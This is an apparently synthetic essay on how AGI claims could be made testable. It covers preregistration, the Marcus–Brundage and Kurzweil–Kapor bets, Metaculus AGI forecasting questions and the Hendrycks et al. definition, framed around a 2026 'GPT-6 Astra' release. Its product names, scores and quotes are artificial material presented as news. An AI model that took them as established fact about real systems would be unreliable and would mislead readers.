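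Some claims from September 2026 come close to this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that maybe the previous model, maybe Astra and maybe the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He did not say which people he meant, how anyone would find out, or what failure by Astra would make him withdraw the suggestion, so no benchmark score could have proved him wrong. ARC Prize also expects to replace its benchmarks, but it said before Astra took the test what a near-perfect score would not prove, so nobody can accuse it of inventing that limit afterwards.

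Freezing a benchmark's tasks and pass mark doesn't stop people from deciding, after a system passes, that a pass is no longer a sign of AGI. To prevent this, they have to accept limits on how they may change the standard once they have seen the score.

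## What does setting the test in advance protect against?

Naming the test before anyone takes it is the simplest way to stop people changing the standard after they have seen a score. Otherwise enthusiasts and sceptics can each pick the test that gives the verdict they wanted. For example, according to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Each side could support its verdict with a true score, enthusiasts using the mathematics and sceptics the command-line tasks.

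Neither of them has to be dishonest. Someone who already suspects that Astra is AGI may sincerely find mathematics the better guide to general intelligence, and think of good reasons for it afterwards. Asking people to be fair therefore does little good, and it is more useful to ask them to choose the test before they know which choice will favour them.

### Preregistration

Scientists have the same problem, and many deal with it by preregistering their studies. Before collecting data, they write down their hypothesis, what they will measure, how many people they will study and how they will analyse the results. They file this plan in a public registry, which records the date, so that readers can compare the finished paper with the plan.

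Suppose a team is testing a drug against heart disease. It could count heart attacks, strokes, deaths or days in hospital, after one year or after five, in all patients or only in men over 60. If the drug does nothing, each comparison still has about a one in twenty chance of crossing the usual threshold for statistical significance. With twenty independent comparisons, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the team publishes only a comparison that crossed the threshold, it will report an effect from a useless drug. Had it registered "heart attacks after five years, all patients" before the trial, it couldn't do this without readers noticing.

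In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Registration came in around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before that year, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those decades, such as the treatments that new drugs had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

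Preregistration only stops researchers from passing off a choice they made after seeing the results as one they made before. It doesn't make a bad measure good. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned, and they can depart from the plan if they say so.

A company that wanted to preregister a claim of AGI would have to write down the standard, the comparison class, the version of the benchmark, the number of attempts, the pass mark, and what it would conclude if the model failed. It would also have to name the harness. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which harness ARC Prize used, so with a pass mark of 80, the choice of harness would determine whether it passed. The company would also have to list every test it intended to run, because readers who see six scores in an announcement can't otherwise tell whether it ran six tests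 or sixty.

### Ten tests, chosen before or after

Some made-up numbers show how much the freedom to choose afterwards matters. Suppose a system is not AGI but has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of ten proposed tests for AGI, and the results are independent. It fails any one test with probability 0.7 and fails all ten with probability 0.7^10, which is about 0.028. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore

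1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.972.

An enthusiast who waits for the results before choosing a test will have a pass to cite about 97% of the time, compared with 30% if they had to name one test in advance.

Sceptics benefit in the same way. Suppose another system really is AGI and has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so a sceptic will have a failure to point to about 65 per cent of the time.

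The table gives the chance that each system gets the verdict "AGI" under four ways of deciding.

| Way of deciding | Not AGI (30% on each test) | AGI (90% on each test) |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast cites any test that the system passed | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Sceptic objects if the system failed any test | Under 0.001% | 35% |
| One test, named beforehand | 30% | 90% |
| Eight or more of ten, named beforehand | 0.2% | 93% |

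The enthusiast's method makes the verdict "AGI" almost worthless, because nearly every system gets it. The sceptic's method hardly ever accepts a system that isn't AGI, but it also rejects most that are. The method in the last row is the best of the four because it uses all ten results and allows two failures. People still have to choose the threshold of eight passes beforehand, because someone who has just watched a favourite system pass seven tests will be tempted to say that seven was always enough.

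Real tests are rarely independent, because a model that does well on one kind of puzzle tends to do well on similar ones. If all ten tests always gave the same result, they would amount to a single test, and the chance of passing at least one would fall back to 30 per cent. For a case in between, suppose the ten tests draw on a common ability, and the system that isn't AGI is equally likely to have a 10 per cent chance on every test or a 50 per cent chance on every test. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of at least one pass is now

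0.5 × (1 − 0.9^10) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^10) ≈ 0.83.

So correlation makes it somewhat less likely that an enthusiast who picks a test afterwards will find one the system has passed. It also weakens the eight-of-ten rule, because a system that passes some of the tests is more likely to pass many. In this example, the chance that the system wrongly passes eight or more rises from 0.16 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Anyone who sets a rule like this should therefore choose tests that differ from one another.

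### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Greg Brockman said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, points out that this is a historical claim rather than a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. The historical claim is also harder to falsify. Bauschard also reports that Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

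In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "blurry". He said OpenAI had at first expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but it hadn't turned out like that at all. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Turing for seeing that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing it with an operational test. Brockman offered no such test for AGI. He came closest when he asked whether a system operates the way you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs, but that leaves each listener to decide what to expect.

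On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he credited OpenAI's Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the GPUs, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to want the test written down before anyone claims that AGI has arrived, even though it doesn't make him wrong.

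It was also his second such announcement of the year. In March he had said "We've achieved AGI", which Kahn (2026) used in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* to show how little people agree on the term. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, in March. AGI could hardly arrive in September if people had already achieved it by then, so perhaps Huang meant something different each time. If he had named a test in March, anyone could have checked whether the systems available then passed it and whether Astra was the first to do so.

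AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its review on 10 September. Since neither man had named a test, the review compares Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid for.

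Astra has been tested directly on the newer benchmarks. Besides the mathematics and command-line scores, it got 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and, with tools, 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But these benchmarks have no agreed score at which a system counts as AGI, so Astra neither met nor missed a standard. The review lists only "prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can originate something that its designers can't account for. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The coffee test, for example, needs a robot as well as a model.

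The review also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems did. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Anyone who counted the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI would be choosing both the test and the system after the fact.

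In one respect, this comparison makes up for nobody having named a test in advance. Turing and the others wrote their proposals before Astra existed, so they can't have tailored them to its strengths. AGI Society also sets out a long list, which avoids the worst kind of selection, where an author cites one favourable test and omits the rest.

But nobody had said beforehand how to combine the proposals. With a list that long, a capable system will almost certainly pass some tests and fail others, as in the calculation above, and readers can choose which ones matter. Making coffee and solving research mathematics are so different that counting how many tests a system passed would mean little. Many of the proposals lack a pass mark, which was the problem with the Turing test in 2014. Huang and Brockman also had not agreed to accept any of them.

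The review is more useful as a list of tests still to run. On 10 September, nobody knew how Astra would do on the tests it hadn't taken. Huang could have picked one, set a pass mark and promised to withdraw his claim if Astra fell short. That would have been a proper preregistration, even if he had made the announcement first.

Fixing a standard in advance stops people from loosening it later, but it doesn't help if the standard was loose to begin with. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* is an example. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, had predicted that a first stage, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Such a system would act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carry out linked tasks over several days, and notice gaps in its own knowledge without reliably filling them. After Astra came out, Forrester announced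 that this was now happening. It deserves some credit for putting its terms in writing first, but those terms include no pass mark, Forrester is judging its own forecast, and few people would call a system "general" if it works in one domain under close supervision.

Some doubters left themselves just as much room to change their standard later. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He may be right, but he didn't say how anyone would recognise a creative spark in the next model. Gary Marcus's position was stronger because he had signed a list of ten tasks twenty months earlier.

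### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a bet on what AI systems would be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. The ten tasks, slightly shortened, are:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
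2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
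7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity, and they are mainly risking their reputations as forecasters.

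The terms cover much of what was missing in September 2026. A panel that both men accept will judge the result. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, and each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two also agreed that a win, meaning eight tasks completed, would be "strong evidence" for the "G" in AGI.

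They have since publicly amended the terms. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, they narrowed it to twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert. The papers rely on results that are already in computer-checkable libraries or nearly so. Marcus had also changed his criteria before. His offer to Elon Musk, described in Marcus (2022), was for $100,000 and required only three tasks out of five. The later bet requires eight out of ten, but it is easier in one respect because it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Raising the threshold would have been moving the goalposts if a machine had already done three of the five tasks, but by Marcus's count none had.

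Marcus and Brundage say that four of the bet's ten tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, two need expertise, and four would stretch the most proficient humans. Brundage needs a system to do eight, which must include at least two from the hardest group. An ordinary adult would manage about four. Brundage would lose if a system did only seven, although hardly anyone alive could do as many. Failing the test would therefore not show that a system falls short of AGI by a less demanding standard, such as "matches a typical adult".

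On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, and that it would be great to see whether Astra could make progress. A news digest, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reports that Marcus later credited Astra with one or two. Both counts are well below eight, but Marcus is one of the bettors, and the judges may disagree with him. Under the agreement, the question is whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, and a task shouldn't fail merely because nobody has tried it. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence about the tenth task, though the bet requires twenty proofs and this is only one. Its play on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth. The Navier–Stokes proof might also be relevant to the ninth, if the judges will call a mathematical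 result "Nobel-calibre" when there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

As these cases show, Marcus and Brundage fixed the tasks and the pass mark but left the judges broad discretion and possibly months to decide. In particular, the panel will decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means. This is still much better than letting either man decide once he knows who would win.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

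The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a similar bet much earlier. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

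Turing left out most of the details a bet needs, so *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) supplies them. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours on each interview. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

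These details mattered in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000 and concluded that he didn't, partly because Goostman's conversations had lasted only five minutes. The dispute over whether the pass mark should be 30 or 50 per cent didn't affect the bet, because its rules already defined a pass. The later success of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in San Diego didn't settle the bet either, since even the longer conversations there lasted only fifteen minutes. Kurzweil may well still win. In October 2025, forecasters gave him an 85 per cent chance on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

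### What a wager settles

If a machine passes under these rules in 2028, Kapor loses the bet, even if he argues afterward that the judges should have had four hours. But he can still deny that the machine is AGI without contradicting himself, since he bet only that no machine would pass this test.

If Marcus lost, he couldn't dismiss the ten tasks as irrelevant, because he signed a statement that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Strong evidence isn't proof, so he could still say that a system wasn't AGI, but he would have to explain what outweighed the evidence. The judges might even support him, because the agreement invites them to rule separately on how general the successful systems are. They could award the bet to Brundage and find in the same decision that the systems were rather narrow.

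A test set in advance binds only the people who sign up to it. A philosopher who thinks that no computer can be intelligent doesn't have to change that view because Marcus lost a bet, and Huang can keep declaring AGI whatever the panel decides. The people whose claims most need a fixed test may also be the least willing to sign up to one. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the same forecast with a later date, which is debatable because the wording differs. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times, and Musk did not reply.

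## What happens to an AGI test that stays fixed for years?

The two bets end in 2027 and 2029. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, has a question about AGI that can stay open until 2200, so its wording has far longer to go out of date. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020, and 1,645 people had entered forecasts by June 2025.

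Each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates. Metaculus combines the forecasts and reports the dates by which the crowd gives the event a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of having happened (the lower quartile, median and upper quartile). When a system meets the written criteria, an administrator resolves the question by entering the date. Forecasters score well if they put a lot of probability near that date. If the wording doesn't determine an answer, the administrator can resolve the question as "Ambiguous", and nobody gets a score. So forecasters do well by predicting how an administrator will apply the criteria, even if they think the criteria have little to do with AGI.

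### The four criteria

The question's author, whom the site lists only as Anthony, asked for a single system that meets four criteria, which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy:

1. Reliably pass the kind of Turing test that a chatbot had to pass to earn the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal in a contest that began in 1991.
2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow", "it" is the door. Change "narrow" to "wide" and "it" is the piano.
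3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, using papers from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 this meant a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

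The comparison class doesn't quite fit the third criterion. About three-quarters of the students who sit the exam score below the 75th percentile, so a typical graduate might not find that score very easy to reach.

The system also has to be "unified", so four separate programs joined together don't count. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. This rule is meant to make success on four very different tasks a sign of general ability. But a single network trained on exactly these four tasks might satisfy the rule without being good at much else.

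### What changed after 2020

In early copies of the question, these criteria define "an artificial general intelligence", a phrase that also appears in its old web address. In later copies, they define only an "AI system", and the title now uses "weakly general AI". Metaculus had made the change by January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reproduced the new title. Readers had complained that the criteria were much weaker than what most people meant by AGI and that many forecasters had probably not read them, which is one likely reason for the change. Another likely reason is that Metaculus needed to distinguish this question from a second, stricter one it had opened about "general AI".

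Renaming the question removed the suggestion that a system that passed would be AGI, but kept the same tasks and pass marks. Forecasters who had relied on the criteria could keep their forecasts, while those who had relied on the title had a reason to predict an earlier date, because "weakly general AI" sounds easier to build than AGI.

The other known change affected the test itself. People were still quoting the limit of ten SAT exams in about 2024, but a copy of the question from March 2026 leaves it out. A model trained on a thousand past exams would have failed the old criterion but could pass the new one. This made the test easier, but it's hard to call it moving the goalposts, because no system had met the other criteria and so the change didn't turn a failure into a pass. It did mean that people who had forecast under the old rule would be scored under a different one.

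Metaculus probably dropped the limit because nobody outside an AI company could check it. The limit was meant to guard against contamination, but companies rarely publish their training data. Old exams are easy to find online, so a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten of them. If Metaculus had kept the clause and applied it strictly, the question might never have resolved, however good AI became at mathematics.

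The rest of the SAT criterion has aged better. The SAT moved from paper to a shorter digital format in 2024, but the question specifies exams from particular years, which testers can still use. The Winograd criterion allows any "comparable" set of sentences, so it doesn't depend on one dataset.

### The contest that stopped

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can look for the machine's weak points and keep pressing on them. The 2018 Loebner Prize final had four judges, four chatbots, four people and four rounds. In each round, a judge had 25 minutes to question one chatbot and one person. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then discontinued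 it.

A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened on 24 September and resolved as "Ambiguous" 33 days later. The 2020 question avoided this because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, which another organiser could run. But someone would then have to decide which features of the contest matter.

Even the medal rule leaves a lot open. Suppose a machine is so humanlike that each judge can only guess. The chance that it fools at least two of the four is

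1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 69%,

because of the 16 equally likely outcomes, one has no judge fooled and four have exactly one. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the medal about three times in ten. The question says the system must pass "reliably". If that meant winning three contests in a row, a perfect imitator would manage it only 32 per cent of the time.

Machines have since passed a Turing test in San Diego, but the judges were undergraduates and paid participants, and the conversations lasted at most fifteen minutes. The result is good evidence that a machine could win silver, though an administrator could reasonably want a test with expert judges first.

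Greater ability can also make this criterion harder to meet. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that someone who could give the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. An ordinary AI assistant would also give itself away by its stiff tone when refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon. A company that wanted its model to pass would have to get it to hide much of what it knows, and the amount to hide would grow as models improved.

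### The game nobody plays

In early Atari research, Montezuma's Revenge was hard because players score points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no guidance. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a trial of Operator, an early OpenAI system that could use a computer. It considers the game the only one of the test's four criteria that AI had not met by 2025.

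The author built a much simpler platform game and had Operator play it. Operator worked out most of the objects in the game but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving upwards. It finished after the author told it to keep pressing "up" anyway. The author concluded that Operator satisfied the original intention of the Montezuma criterion, although it couldn't meet the criterion as written. That conclusion is generous, because the criterion is about learning a game from what is on the screen, and a person had supplied the one fact Operator couldn't get from the screen.

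More recent models play much better. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and that Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, which is well under the Montezuma limit. But Pokémon players can take their time choosing a move, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The models may also have read guides to either game, and it isn't clear whether a system that has read a guide has learned "based on just visual inputs".

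Somebody could settle much of this by letting a leading model play the game for 100 hours and publishing the result. But there is no prize, and a company gains little from beating an Atari game from 1984. In a discussion of the question, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worth doing. If so, the forecast partly depends on how much companies care about beating the game.

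### Two later questions

The stricter question asks for things that "at least some humans" can do, instead of things a typical graduate finds easy. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, copied the question's text in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. It has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions. It also has to average 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions from many fields and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

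This question can resolve even if nobody runs all the tests. It resolves when a system demonstrably meets every criterion, when its developers confidently and credibly state that it can, or when a committee decides by majority vote that it does. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author. A company could therefore resolve the question without building a model Ferrari, if people believed its claim that its system could meet the criteria. The AGI announcements of September 2026 wouldn't have been enough, because neither Huang nor Brockman said that Astra could do these four things.

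Metaculus has edited this question too. The text on Manifold requires at least 75 per cent in every subject of the exam set and an average of 90. In a copy from 15 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the average requirement remains. The set has 57 subjects, so a system could now score 60 per cent in one and still pass by averaging just under 91 in the rest. The old minimum tested breadth, which is supposed to be the point of general intelligence, but it also made the result depend on the worst-written of the 57 exams. In the March 2026 copy, the link to the model car's assembly guide leads to an archived page from January 2025.

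Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about the Kurzweil and Kapor bet, also wrote Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), which he presented as a clearer definition of AGI than an earlier one. It has a single task, and he defined each word in the title. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants are experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. That is a low pass mark for such a demanding test, since with five human participants the machine has to beat only one.

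Barnett's question names no prize, exam or game that could disappear. Because the judges must know how contemporary systems fail, the test gets harder as people learn more about AI, even though its wording stays the same. Someone still has to organise the test, and Metaculus administrators have to judge whether it was well designed. It also covers only what a judge can find out through conversation. Even so, Manifold uses it as a suggested standard for its own market on the arrival of AGI, *AGI When*.

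In October 2025 the median forecast for Barnett's question was 10 May 2029, about four years earlier than for the stricter question. Both require a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and the stricter question's other written tests look easier than that. Its model car test therefore probably explains much of the gap, though only 175 people had forecast on Barnett's question, compared with about 1,800 on the other.

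### Why did the forecast move later?

AI improved quickly between June 2025 and June 2026, yet the median date for the 2020 question moved later by more than sixteen months. The table shows this median and, where available, the stricter question's median for the same month. Metaculus published the last pair sometime between July and October 2026.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | Stricter question |
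|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The simplest explanation for the later median is that time passed without the question resolving. In June 2025 the crowd gave a 25 per cent chance that it would resolve by 20 November 2025. Once that date had passed, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have spread the remaining 75 per cent over later dates. The new median would be halfway through that remainder, where the old forecast reached 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 per cent. The old forecast reached 50 per cent in February 2027 and 75 per cent in December 2029. Halfway between those dates is July 2028, but the new median would be somewhat earlier because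 the forecast gave less probability to later dates. The actual median in March 2026 was April 2028. The passage of time could therefore explain most of the change, even if nobody became more pessimistic about AI.

Forecasts on the stricter question support this. Their median moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026, while the median for the 2020 question moved six months later. If forecasters had simply lost confidence in AI, both medians should have moved later. The crowd had put little probability on the stricter question resolving before 2028, so it had little to redistribute when those months passed. Both medians did move later between March and June 2026, so forecasters may have become somewhat more pessimistic about AI in general that spring.

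Another possible explanation is that forecasters started reading the criteria. In October 2025, the leading "key factors" users had listed for the question included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. None concerned the Loebner Prize or Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that many people were forecasting AI progress in general. But in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against it specifically because of the Atari game and the rule about a unified system. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. If other people gradually noticed the same obstacles, the median would have moved later for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

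Having no one willing to run the test would have the same effect, and we can't use the medians to separate the two causes. Dropping the SAT limit should have moved the forecast earlier, but the other causes outweighed any effect it had.

After June 2026 both medians fell sharply, the stricter question's by more than two years. The two questions share no Atari game or prize contest, so the most likely cause is something that affects both, such as better models. The latest figures may include reactions to Astra, depending on their exact date.

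### What critics can do with precise criteria

The 2020 question's four tasks are short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do an office job that takes weeks of sustained work. The stricter question could be too demanding, since a system that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would fail it.

But people can make these objections only because the author wrote the criteria down. Someone can object that the Atari game is irrelevant, and someone else can agree but still defend the Turing test. Critics had far fewer specifics to dispute when Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". Precise criteria also make mistakes easier to catch. For example, the write-up of the Operator experiment describes the Turing test in the 2020 question as two hours long, but that requirement belongs to the stricter question.

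Written criteria also let people judge separately whether a system has passed and whether it is AGI. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* separates the two. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop really new abilities on its own, might still meet the stricter criteria. When the Metaculus question resolves, the market will resolve "no" if the creator is comfortable calling the winning system AGI, and "yes" otherwise. At one point traders put the chance of "yes" at 76 per cent. Only a handful of people had bet, and the creator's opinion will decide the outcome, so the figure is weak evidence that the criteria are too easy. But a trader who is confident that a system will meet all four criteria by 2030, and equally confident that it won't be AGI, can bet on each separately.

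## How can a definition of AGI be made precise enough to test?

The Metaculus questions start from a list of tasks, so critics can ask what an Atari game has to do with AGI. Other people start from a standard, such as matching a well-educated adult, and then look for tasks that would show whether a system meets it. The relevance of that standard is easier to defend, but "well-educated adult" doesn't tell a tester what to do. Before anyone can reach a verdict with it, its author has to settle six things:

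1. Which tasks or abilities count. The standard might cover everything people do, or only what they can do at a computer (or, for the AI researcher François Chollet, how efficiently a system learns new skills).
2. Whom the system has to match, and in which year.
3. How to combine the scores from different tasks.
4. The pass mark.
5. Which tools the system may use, and whether the people in the comparison get them too.
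6. Whether the system has to work on its own or may have a person directing it.

Whether an AI counts as AGI can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. One definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. An online post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, objects to thresholds that almost no human meets, because people then call AGI a "human-level" milestone while saying that it is very far away. The year of the comparison also matters, because what people can do changes. If accountants in 2035 use AI to do a week's work in a morning, matching an accountant will be much harder than it was in 2020.

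### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., October 2025) proposes that an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To turn this phrase into tests, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and each broad ability into many narrow ones. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

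Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 of 100 points. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
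| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that habits and learned routines don't cover. Induction is worth 4 of its 10 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. One planning task is to arrange a 14-day trip that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with full marks for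 deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

Some of these weights look odd. A system loses one point if it can't work out a rule from feedback, and the same if it is slow with a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that weighting the ten abilities equally is one reasonable choice among others. If long-term memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score 51 instead of 57.

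Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires. Many graduates would presumably fall short, so the standard is more demanding than "well-educated adult" suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues described the tasks, gave examples and invited people to test AI systems with the best tests available at the time, rather than publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can do the grading, and two graders may arrive at different scores. Few scores have appeared. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety announced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI by this definition. But in August 2026, a year after the release of GPT-5, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still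 listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, in a harness that lets it work as an agent, but he didn't redo the scoring.

### When one ability is missing

Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average score is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81 per cent, which sounds close to AGI. Its minimum score is 0, and so is its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

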